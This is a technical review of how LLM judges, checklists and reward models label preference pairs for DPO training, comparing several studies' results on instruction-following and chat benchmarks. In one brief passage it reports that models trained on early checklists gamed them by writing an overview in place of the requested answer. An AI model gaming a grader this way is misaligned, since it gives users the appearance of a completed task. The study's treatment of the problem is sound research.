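The simplest way to get a checklist is to show a model the prompt and ask for one. Viswanathan and colleagues worried that this "direct" method mostly repeats the prompt as questions. In their own candidate-based method, four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first write responses of varying quality to the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads these responses, writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared the two kinds of checklist blind on 50 prompts, they preferred the candidate-based one for 56% and the direct one for 38%. The biggest difference was in whether each item tested only one thing.

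Models trained on early versions of the checklists sometimes satisfied them by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added the same item to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. To satisfy it, a response must address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone.

To score an item, the judge reads the prompt, one response and one question, then returns a number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The researchers sample 25 scores and take the mean, citing Wang and colleagues' finding that a judge's mean score is more accurate than its most likely one. They sample at temperature 1.3, which flattens the judge's probabilities, so the mean is close to the probability-weighted score but does not estimate it exactly.

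Language models are poor at counting letters or words, so some items also get a short Python program. The model that writes the programs has instructions to do so only when code can check the requirement exactly, as with the number of paragraphs or the presence of a keyword. The program's verdict counts as 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of that and the judge's mean. The total score of response $y$ is then

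$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i(y)$ is its score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the item's weight. The response with the higher total becomes the chosen one.

### A translation that the plain judge could not grade

One of the researchers' examples is a request to translate a short greeting into Spanish. The first response is a correct translation. The second starts with a few Spanish words and turns into a jumble of English, Chinese and punctuation. The plain judge gave both responses an average score of 100.

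The checklist for this prompt has two equally weighted items: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. The judge's average over the items was 95.2 for the correct response and 0 for the garbled one, while the program gave both 100. The item-by-item scores are not published, so the calculation below assumes that the program checked only the language and that the judge gave each response the same score on both items. It also leaves out the universal item. The correct response then gets $(95.2+100)/2 = 97.6$ for language and 95.2 for accuracy, or 96.4 on average. The garbled one gets 50 and 0, or 25 on average. The checklist would therefore label the pair correctly, with a margin of about 71, despite the program's mistake. The plain judge's margin is zero, so the filter would probably have dropped the pair.

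Skywork also ranked these two responses correctly, at 25.5 and 0. But when a user asked for a sentence with the word "dense", Skywork gave two good sentences 33.1 and 8.0. That margin of 25.1 is almost the same as the margin between a correct translation and gibberish, so a filter based on Skywork's margins would treat the two pairs alike. The checklist judge gave the two sentences 97.3 and 96.6.

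The researchers chose these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how often the plain judge failed. It is surprising that a 72-billion-parameter model would give gibberish full marks 25 times in a row. In another example, on dyspraxia in the fire service, the same judge gave a sensible answer 100 and a garbled one 0.

### The trained models

The table shows the results on five benchmarks. The IFEval column is the mean of four accuracy measures, the FollowBench column is the average share of constraints that a response satisfies, and the AlpacaEval column is the length-corrected win rate.

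| Labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 66.9 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback-style | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 | 65.4 |
| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 | 63.4 |
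| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 | 67.8 |

The published IFEval average for Skywork is 76.0, but the four IFEval measures average 76.4. FollowBench also has a stricter measure, the share of responses that satisfy every constraint. The table leaves it out because three of the five entries for UltraFeedback-style labels are identical to the plain judge's, and the published average for those labels doesn't match the entries.

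Training on the plain judge's labels made the model worse on all five benchmarks, although the drop on Arena-Hard is tiny and becomes a gain of 1.6 points after correcting for style. Skywork's labels produced a better model than the plain judge's on every benchmark except FollowBench, by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, 5.9 on InFoBench and 8.1 on AlpacaEval. On FollowBench, the share of fully correct responses fell from 71.4% to 69.5% with Skywork's labels and 70.3% with the plain judge's, but rose to 75.3% with checklists.

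Checklists were the only labels that improved every benchmark, but the paper's title is too strong. Skywork's labels did better on both tests of general chat, narrowly on Arena-Hard and clearly on AlpacaEval, and the two methods' means over all five benchmarks differ by only 0.9 points. InFoBench and FollowBench break each prompt into separate requirements, much as a checklist does, so they suit a model trained on checklists. Some of the gains are also very small, such as the rise in accuracy from 72.5% to 72.6% on the strictest IFEval measure. The results seem to come from one training run per method, and the researchers mention moderate variance on IFEval.

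The UltraFeedback-style row suggests that part of the gain doesn't require prompt-specific questions. With the same judge, replacing one overall score with scores for four general aspects raised the mean by 2.0 points, compared with 4.4 for checklists. The two runs also differed in rating scale and learning rate, so this is only a rough indication.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the starting model to imitate responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. This lowered the starting model's Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6, so copying the stronger model's answers would not have produced the gains from checklists. Checklists were less useful for the base Qwen2.5-7B model, which had no instruction fine-tuning. They raised its share of fully correct FollowBench responses from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8%.

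The study agrees with *AIR* that accuracy on RewardBench was a poor guide to how well the trained model performed. Checklist scores were right on 88.5% of the reasoning pairs and 71.4% of the safety pairs, while both classifiers were above 97% and 90%, respectively. The test somewhat understates the checklists' accuracy, because here the researchers wrote them without candidate responses. They also say that the method is no substitute for safety training.

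### What 25 samples buy

Sampling 25 scores per item takes a lot of computing time. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, grading took 32 hours with 3 samples per item, 40 with 5, 72 with 10 and 92 with 25. The time grew much more slowly than the number of samples, probably because the judge processes each prompt only once, however many scores it samples.

On IFEval and InFoBench, models did about equally well whether their training scores were averaged over 3, 5, 10 or 25 samples. On FollowBench, using fewer than 25 samples gave less consistent gains, with clear losses on constraints about the content of an answer or the situation it describes. The researchers suggest that a noisy score is good enough for most prompts, but that difficult and ambiguous constraints need a less noisy one. The random error of a mean of 5 samples is about 2.2 times that of a mean of 25, so pairs with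 close scores would be the most likely to be mislabelled.

Extra sampling can't be the main reason for the checklist's advantage over the plain judge on IFEval and InFoBench. At 25 samples per item, a checklist with five questions and the universal item gets 150 judge scores per response, while the plain judge gets 25. At 3 samples per item, the same checklist gets only 18, yet the trained model still did about as well on both benchmarks.

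The study doesn't compare averaged scores with greedy ones, so it doesn't test the finding in *AIR* that training on greedy scores produces a better model.

### Where the two studies differ

| | *AIR* | Checklist study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction fine-tuning only | Finished chat model |
| Judge | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct; Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in a repeat of the prompt comparison | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
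| Scores | 0 to 9, most likely digit | 0 to 100, mean of 25 samples |
| Responses | From 17 models, including the starting model | Both from the starting model |
| Filtering | Tied pairs drop out | Only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences stay |
| Who writes the questions | An 8-billion-parameter model that sees only the prompt | A 72-billion-parameter model that also sees sample responses |
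| How the judge answers them | All questions for both responses in one prompt | One question about one response at a time |
| From answers to a total | The judge picks a total, guided by the number of yes answers | Weighted average by formula |
| Programs | None | For some items |

### Classifier against judge

The classifier is nearly the same in both studies, so the results probably differ because of the judge's scores or the pairs. Model families don't explain the difference, because in both studies the judge belonged to the same family as the starting model and the Skywork classifier did not, which should have favoured the judge both times. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain it either, because the results conflict even on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which both studies used.

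The two studies may seem to conflict largely because the researchers read the judge's scores differently. In *AIR*, greedy scores beat the classifier's labels by 1.4 points and five-sample averages by 1.9, so the classifier was probably half a point better than the averaged judge. The classifier also beat an averaged judge in the checklist study. The half-point gap in *AIR* could be due to chance, but the two studies may not conflict at all.

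The filtering in the checklist study also suggests that the judge's advantage in *AIR* came from dropping close pairs. A margin filter removed such pairs for the classifiers, and presumably for the plain judge as well, and the judge had no advantage in that study.

The source of the responses may also matter. Two responses from one model are usually closer in quality than responses from 17 different ones. A judge that gives 100 to most acceptable answers will often score such pairs as ties, whereas a classifier can always pick one response, rightly or wrongly. He and colleagues found that a model trained with only on-policy pairs scored 2.6 points lower than one trained with mixed pairs, but they did not test whether the better annotator depends on the kind of pair.

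Another possible explanation is that the classifier in *AIR* received a prompt meant for a chat model, which would have put it at a disadvantage. The plain judge in the checklist study may also have been bad, since training on its labels made the model worse. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. The most useful experiment would give a classifier and a judge the same pairs and the same filter, and read the judge's scores both ways.

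### Detailed criteria: help or harm

The disagreement about criteria is harder to explain. In *AIR*, prompts with checklists led to lower Arena-Hard scores than the same kind of prompt without them. The difference was 2.3 points in the main run, 1.9 with the Qwen judge and 3.5 with UltraFeedback prompts. In the checklist study, checklists raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points over the plain judge. Both studies used Arena-Hard, so benchmarks that favour checklists can't account for the opposite results.

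Some of the differences in the table matter little. The repeat of *AIR* used the same Qwen judge as the checklist study, and checklists still didn't help, although they lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. Checklists also clearly beat the plain judge without the programs. The trained model's FollowBench responses were fully correct in 73.8% of cases, compared with 75.3% with the programs and 70.3% with the plain judge. The filter that looks for a large difference on a single item worked about as well as one based on the total score, as long as the researchers discarded a moderate share of the pairs.

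The quality of the questions is a more likely cause. Viswanathan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training a model with direct checklists, which come from the prompt alone, as in *AIR*.

| Labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, constraints met | FollowBench, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 |
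| Direct checklists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

Direct checklists were clearly worse than candidate-based ones on IFEval and FollowBench, and they no longer improved every benchmark. They still beat the plain judge in every column, so hiding the sample responses from the question writer isn't enough to make checklists harmful, at least on tests of instruction-following. The published IFEval average for direct checklists is 76.9, but the four measures beside it average 75.8. The researchers didn't report Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval results for direct checklists.

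The remaining difference is the size of the question writer, 8 billion parameters against 72 billion, which neither study varied. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. In that study, a model wrote criteria by contrasting better and worse responses, and only criteria that led a judge to pick the known winner were kept. Two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on this data, one to write criteria and one to judge by them, averaged 70.1% accuracy on ten tests. The same model without this training, doing both jobs, averaged 57.7%. Small models seem to need help with the task, but the training improved the writer and the judge together, so the figures don't show how much of the problem was bad criteria.

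Evidence on judges' accuracy suggests that criteria help more reliably when a judge compares two responses than when it scores one at a time. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways. When choosing between two responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When scoring single responses, every judge did better with some types of checklist than with none, and worse with others. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

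Liu and colleagues also found that criteria improved pairwise choices. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge, criteria from GPT-4.1-Mini raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. Nearly half of that gain comes from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Criteria seem to help a judge detect broken instructions but can make it less accurate when the difference in quality is more general. They would therefore be more useful for IFEval or FollowBench than for the mostly general benchmarks in *AIR*, though this doesn't explain the Arena-Hard result.

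Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained both a criteria writer and a judge, in turns. The writer earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to the response that the dataset marks as better. Much as in the checklist prompt of *AIR*, the judge sees both responses and works through every criterion before deciding, but it chooses one response, while the judge in *AIR* scored each. Xu and colleagues used their judge to label on-policy pairs for DPO, keeping only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped, and report that the resulting models were better. So criteria can produce useful labels even when the judge sees two responses at once, if the writer and the judge are both trained for it.

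How the judge's answers are turned into a total may matter most. Suppose response A meets five requirements fully, and response B meets four fully and the fifth only just. With yes-or-no answers, both get five out of five, so the preference has to depend on something else. If the judge instead scores each item from 0 to 100 and gives B a 60 on the fifth, the averages are 100 and 92, and A wins. Calculating the total with a formula also ensures that it reflects the judge's answers. Neither study tested this, but a developer could easily do so by scoring the same checklist items both ways and comparing the labels.

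Even with graded scores, items that every response passes shrink the margin. In the example, a 40-point difference on one item becomes 8 points in the total. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving more weight to items on which the candidate responses to a prompt differ. With Qwen3-8B, the paper reports an 11.8% improvement in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and better results than earlier checklist methods or reward models that give one overall score.

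The choice of responses is a weaker explanation. The published version of the checklist study adds that the method also works off-policy, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, so its benefits don't depend on a model learning from its own responses.

Finally, the two studies compared checklists with different alternatives. In *AIR*, training on labels made without checklists raised the average benchmark score by about seven points. In the checklist study, training on the plain judge's labels lowered the average, which left much more room for improvement. The strongest labels in *AIR* came from a short pointwise prompt that produced scores from 0 to 9 with greedy decoding. Neither study compared that prompt with a checklist applied to one response at a time.

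## How scoring changes which pairs are used

Greedy pointwise scores may have worked well in *AIR* partly because ties kept many close pairs out of the training set. This is an inference that no published experiment has tested directly, and it has some weak points.

### Four responses scored three ways

Suppose a judge scores four responses, A to D, to one prompt. The table shows the pairs that result from greedy pointwise scores, from probability-weighted scores, and from pairwise scores averaged over both orders.

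| Pair | Greedy scores | Weighted scores | Two-order means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7, 7: dropped | 7.3, 6.8: A chosen | 7, 6.5: A chosen |
| A and C | 7, 6: A chosen | 7.3, 6.4: A chosen | 7, 6: A chosen |
| A and D | 7, 6: A chosen | 7.3, 5.9: A chosen | 7, 5.5: A chosen |
| B and C | 7, 6: B chosen | 6.8, 6.4: B chosen | 6.5, 6: B chosen |
| B and D | 7, 6: B chosen | 6.8, 5.9: B chosen | 7, 6: B chosen |
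| C and D | 6, 6: dropped | 6.4, 5.9: C chosen | 6, 6: dropped |

The greedy scores give four pairs, the weighted scores six and the two-order means five. The three methods never pick opposite winners for the same pair, so any difference between the trained models would come from which pairs are used. With greedy scores, the chosen response is always A or B. The weighted scores add a pair that trains the model to prefer C, which is worse than both A and B.

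Greedy scores mostly remove close pairs, but not always the closest ones. If a greedy score is roughly the weighted score rounded to a whole number, two responses whose weighted scores differ by 0.2 get different greedy scores about 20% of the time, and two that differ by 0.9 do so about 90% of the time. In this example, greedy scores drop the pair A and B, whose weighted scores differ by 0.5, and keep the pair B and C, whose weighted scores differ by 0.4.

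The figures below illustrate how much this could change a dataset. They assume that the weighted scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that each kind of score is a weighted score rounded to a coarser or finer step, and that the developer picks pairs at random from those that don't tie.

| Scores | Step | Pairs that tie | Remaining pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
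|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 27% | 9% |
| Two-order mean | 0.5 | 14% | 16% |
| Mean of five runs | 0.2 | 6% | 23% |
| Probability-weighted | none | 0% | 28% |

A dataset of 30,000 pairs, the size used in *AIR*, would contain about 2,800 close pairs with greedy scores and 8,300 with weighted scores. The chosen responses would also be about 0.15 points better on average with greedy scores, because the winner of a close pair tends to be barely better than a typical response.

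### Margins and score levels in AIR

He et al. tested the effect of margins separately. They used greedy pointwise scores throughout, divided the pairs into three groups by margin, and trained a model on each group, keeping the datasets similar in size. The model trained on margins of 2 or 3 did best, scoring on average 1.29 points higher than the model trained on margins of 1 and 5.42 points higher than the one trained on margins of 4 or more.

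The advantage over narrow margins was 3.35 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.2 on Arena-Hard. Wide margins did worse on both, by 7.42 and 11.8 points. The researchers suggest that very easy comparisons lead to overfitting. Most of the response models had average scores between 6 and 7, so a margin of 4 usually requires a rejected response with an unusually low score, and the model may learn little from being trained to avoid mistakes it rarely makes.

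A second test varied the score of the chosen response and kept the distribution of margins the same. Training on pairs with a chosen response scored 8 or above beat training on pairs with one scored 6 or below by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. This is several times the difference between the judge prompts. Because the margins were equal, the rejected responses in the high group were also better, so the gain isn't purely an effect of the chosen response. The groups probably also covered different prompts, because a prompt that every model answers badly has no response scored 8 or above. Both tests gave the same ranking with the Qwen judge.

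The gains are smaller over an ordinary mixture of pairs than over the worst group. In the experiment with 14,000 pairs, restricting the greedy-scored data to moderate margins raised the average by 0.45 points, and also favouring high scores added another 1.36.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much selection could contribute to the 1.4-point gap between greedy and weighted scores. Models trained on greedy pointwise labels averaged 43.45 with 30,000 pairs and 42.15 with 14,000, so roughly halving the data lowered the average by 1.3 points. If pairs less than 0.5 points apart had no effect on training, the weighted dataset would contain about a fifth fewer useful pairs than the greedy one, which would lower its score by about 0.4 points. The higher quality of the greedy dataset's chosen responses could add to the gap. The high and low groups in the second test were at least two points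 apart on the judge's scale, so a one-point difference on that scale corresponds to at most about 4.7 benchmark points, and the 0.15-point difference between the chosen responses to at most 0.7.

Together, these account for up to 1.1 of the 1.4 points. The estimate relies on an assumed spread of scores and treats the whole 9.35-point difference as an effect of quality, so it is probably too high. It still suggests that selection could have an effect of the right size.

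### A better chosen response or a wider gap

Dropping ties both widens the average gap and improves the average chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tries to separate the two effects, using the same starting model as *AIR* and ranking five responses per prompt with the same Skywork classifier. When the worst response was always the rejected one, choosing the best response instead of the fourth-best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Keeping the best response as the chosen one but rejecting the second-best instead of the worst lowered the win rate only to 33.6%.

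The paper also derives the model that minimises the DPO loss on a given dataset:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and the rejected responses. Under this formula, near-ties would dilute the data. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 3. If near-ties come to make up a fifth of the pairs, and this kind of answer is 20% of each side in them, its overall shares become 28% and 12%, and the ratio falls to 2.3. The model would still shift toward this kind of answer, but by less. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which is only approximately true for pairs sorted by score.

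In a further experiment, the researchers kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap by using worse rejected responses. This raised the win rate by only 0.8 and 1.4 points in two comparisons. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from wider gaps at supposedly constant quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons also had higher average rewards.

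These small effects don't settle what effect near-ties have, because the smallest average gap in the experiment was 1.34 units of reward. For a classifier trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, that gap means a 79% chance that the chosen response is preferred.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested pairs with closer scores. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model being trained and scored them with ArmoRM, one of the classifiers in the checklist study. They then picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. These form 21 kinds of pair, and they trained a separate model on each kind, for each of four starting models. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the pairs in which the chosen response was the best of the 200.

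| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The chosen response is the same in every row, so only the rejected one can explain the differences. Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. Rejecting the worst response worked less well, which fits the poor results of wide margins in *AIR*. The model trained with the worst responses as the rejected ones also reached the lowest training loss, so it had learned its training pairs well but gained less from them.

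The bottom row shows that an excellent chosen response helps little when the rejected one is almost as good. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 200 responses lies about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap in that row is about 0.75. Two random responses from one model differ by less than this about 40% of the time. The bottom row may exaggerate the problem, since choosing the highest of 200 rewards favours responses that the classifier overrates. Xiao and colleagues report that none of the 84 models fell below its starting point, so even these pairs seem to have been nearly useless rather than harmful.

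The chosen response doesn't always need to be high quality either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used the same Tulu starting model with chosen responses from a Qwen model of only 3 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tulu model, whose DPO data had far better chosen responses. A consistent difference in quality between two weak responses can evidently be enough, but a near-tie lacks that difference.

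### Why close pairs might do harm

The poor results from close pairs are surprising because, in statistical theory, these comparisons should be the most informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the reward gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better response wins. This is 0.25 for two equal responses and 0.045 for a reward gap of 3.

The argument assumes that labels are random draws. Two nearly equal responses would then each win about half the time, and DPO would learn that they are nearly equal. But a judge with weighted scores gives the same verdict every time, however small the margin. If it adds a tenth of a point for length, the longer response wins every pair with a smaller true gap. With greedy scores, most of these pairs would tie and be dropped. Labels on close pairs can therefore contain the systematic errors that harm DPO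 most, and dropping the pairs removes those errors.

DPO's loss may also cause harm. It depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the probabilities of both responses fall, as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It is more likely when the responses are similar, since lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

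Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, give this as the likely reason close pairs make results worse. They found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback had scores less than one point apart. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three margin groups, the results got worse as the margins narrowed.

However, they argue against discarding the close pairs. They first ran DPO on the clearer pairs, from the widest margin to the narrowest, and then used the 7,387 closest pairs for ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Compared with plain DPO on all the pairs, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 20.4 to 16.6. Raising the cut-off for a close pair from 0.5 points to 1 erased the AlpacaEval 2 gain, lowering the win rate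 to 6.5%. At 1.5 points, the win rate was 3.8%, about where the model had started.

So a close pair can contain a response worth imitating even when the comparison is of little use, but that doesn't justify keeping such pairs if a developer uses only standard DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that in translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to standard DPO made the trained models worse, while losses modified to allow for ties could include them without this harm.

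### Weak points in the explanation

The most serious problem is that *AIR* doesn't fully describe how pairs were picked in its annotation tests. The paper gives the number of responses per prompt and says only that "we construct preference pairs". It doesn't specify whether the researchers excluded ties, whether every remaining pair was eligible, or whether averaged scores had to differ by a minimum amount.

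The ShareGPT collection had 33,717 prompts after filtering, enough for each of the 30,000 pairs to come from a different prompt, so it matters how the researchers chose the pair for each prompt. If they took one random pair without a tie, the explanation works as described. If they took the best response against the worst, close pairs would have been rare with any kind of score. Weighted scores should then have had an advantage, because greedy scores often tie at the top and leave the choice of the best response to chance. In Landesberg's test with four candidates per prompt, at least two responses shared the top whole-number score 99% of the time.

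Labels from different judge prompts agree closely, which fits the explanation better, since two methods that label most pairs alike can still train different models if they use different pairs. But He and colleagues didn't report how closely greedy and weighted readings of the same prompt agree, and agreement about winners doesn't show what happened to pairs that one method scored as ties.

The explanation also predicts part of the ranking incorrectly. By the estimate above, weighted scores include the most close pairs, followed by five-run means and two-order means, so weighted scores should have trained the worst model. But five-run means and the basic pairwise prompt trailed greedy scores by slightly more than weighted scores did. Sampling noise could explain this for the five-run means. Selection alone doesn't explain why pairwise scoring did at least as badly as weighted scoring, but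 a bias in the pairwise labels might.

Another result in *AIR* seems to contradict the explanation. Training on prompts whose five responses had similar scores (a variance of at most 1.5) produced better models than training on prompts with more varied scores, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Pairs from such prompts mostly have narrow margins. However, the responses were probably all good, since most of the response models scored well on average, and their high quality may have outweighed the narrow margins.

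The most recent evidence suggests that margins may matter little in some pipelines. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o scoring responses from 0 to 6. As they raised the minimum margin from 1 to 5, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-corrected win rate varied by no more than 2.4 points. Each setting had a single training run, and GPT-4o also graded the final models. The candidates included GPT-4o's own responses, and the main procedure accepted a chosen response only if it scored at least 5. If the margin test used the same rule, the chosen responses were good at every setting, which would explain the margin's small effect.

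### Separating selection from labels

Two other studies from 2026 show that the choice of pairs can matter even when little or nothing else changes. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) started with 160,800 pairs that people had already labelled and trained Pythia-2.8B on either half or 60% of them. Pairs selected for their information content produced better models than an arbitrary subset of the same size, as judged by GPT-4.1. The labels were the same, so only the selection can explain the difference. The selection criterion ignores scores and measures how differently the model's parameters affect the two responses. By this measure, two near-copies add almost no information, while two equally good answers with different content can add a lot.

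In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied tasks in which an output has to meet two conditions. They compared two ways of combining the scores for these conditions, keeping the starting model, scoring model, pool of responses and number of pairs the same. The DPO-trained models reached 0.311 with one method and 0.134 with the other. As in *AIR*, the result is ambiguous because the combined score determines both which pairs the model sees and which output wins.

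To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of which pairs are used, an experiment should change one at a time, starting with the labels. Three models would be enough to compare greedy and weighted scores.

| Model | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs without a greedy tie | Greedy scores |
| 2 | The same pairs as model 1 | Weighted scores |
| 3 | A random sample of all pairs | Weighted scores |

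A difference between models 1 and 2 could come only from the labels, and a difference between models 2 and 3 only from the selection. All three models should train on one pair per prompt from the same set of prompts, so that the mixture of prompts stays constant. The researchers should repeat every run with several random seeds. The same design works for comparing pointwise and pairwise labelling prompts if models 1 and 2 use only pairs on which both labelling prompts give a winner.

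A fourth model could use weighted scores with a minimum margin. This is closest to current practice, since many developers already filter by margin. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese dataset of about a million pairs, keeps two responses only if their scores differ by more than 2. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the best response to a general prompt must score above 6 out of 10 and lead the worst by at least 2. Such filters can leave few pairs. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) required three judges to agree on the winner and at least one to give a gap of 1.5 points, which left 359 pairs from 2,134 questions.

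A threshold that suits one annotator may not suit another. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which builds a margin into the training loss, found that the best margin depends on how widely a dataset's reward gaps are spread. For the fourth model, removing the same share of pairs that greedy scoring drops would therefore be fairer than using a fixed point threshold.

Counting how often the two sets of scores disagree on the pairs without a greedy tie would give part of the answer without any training. If they disagree on 2% of 30,000 pairs, only 600 labels differ, and those are unlikely to explain a gap of 1.4 points unless nearly all of them err in the same direction.

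## Human votes and the limits of automatic grading

Language models graded many of the results in *AIR* and the checklist study, so some of the differences may reflect the graders' biases. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human voters instead in an earlier DPO experiment, reported in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on labels from a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena. They wanted cheap tests of a reward model that predict how good a model trained on its labels will be, and published these tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

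### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Most prompts came from Chatbot Arena, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (exam questions on many subjects) and MATH (competition problems). Each of the nine reward models scored all 16 responses. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same ranks used for every reward model. Each dataset had 8,000 on-policy pairs from the same prompts, but the pairs differed, so the experiment, like *AIR*, can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of which pairs are used.

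All nine annotators were classifier reward models. Frick and colleagues also tested generative judges on PPE but did not train any models on the judges' labels, so the votes cannot be used to compare judges with classifiers as annotators.

For six days in September 2024, the trained models competed only with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 blind votes. The Arena score is a Bradley-Terry estimate on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. The last column shows how often each reward model agreed with 16,038 earlier Arena votes, leaving out ties.

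| Labels from | Arena score | 95% interval | Adjusted for style | Agreement with earlier votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 | 59.1% |
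| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 | 60.6% |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 | 59.3% |
| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 1152 | |

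The model trained on the best labels should beat the starting model in about 55% of votes, compared with only 57% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Four of the nine sets of labels produced no visible improvement. Larger annotators did not reliably produce better results. The annotator with 340 billion parameters came last, and InternLM2-7B-Reward did clearly better than the 20-billion-parameter version.

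The two winning reward models, both called Athene, share authors with the paper. Blind voting protects the comparison from favouritism, but the benchmark's designers and the models' developers may have had similar ideas about what a good reward model should do.

### What predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's plain accuracy on individual human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure they tried. They report a correlation of 0.77, which rises to 0.80 when the prompt categories where the reward model is weaker count for more.

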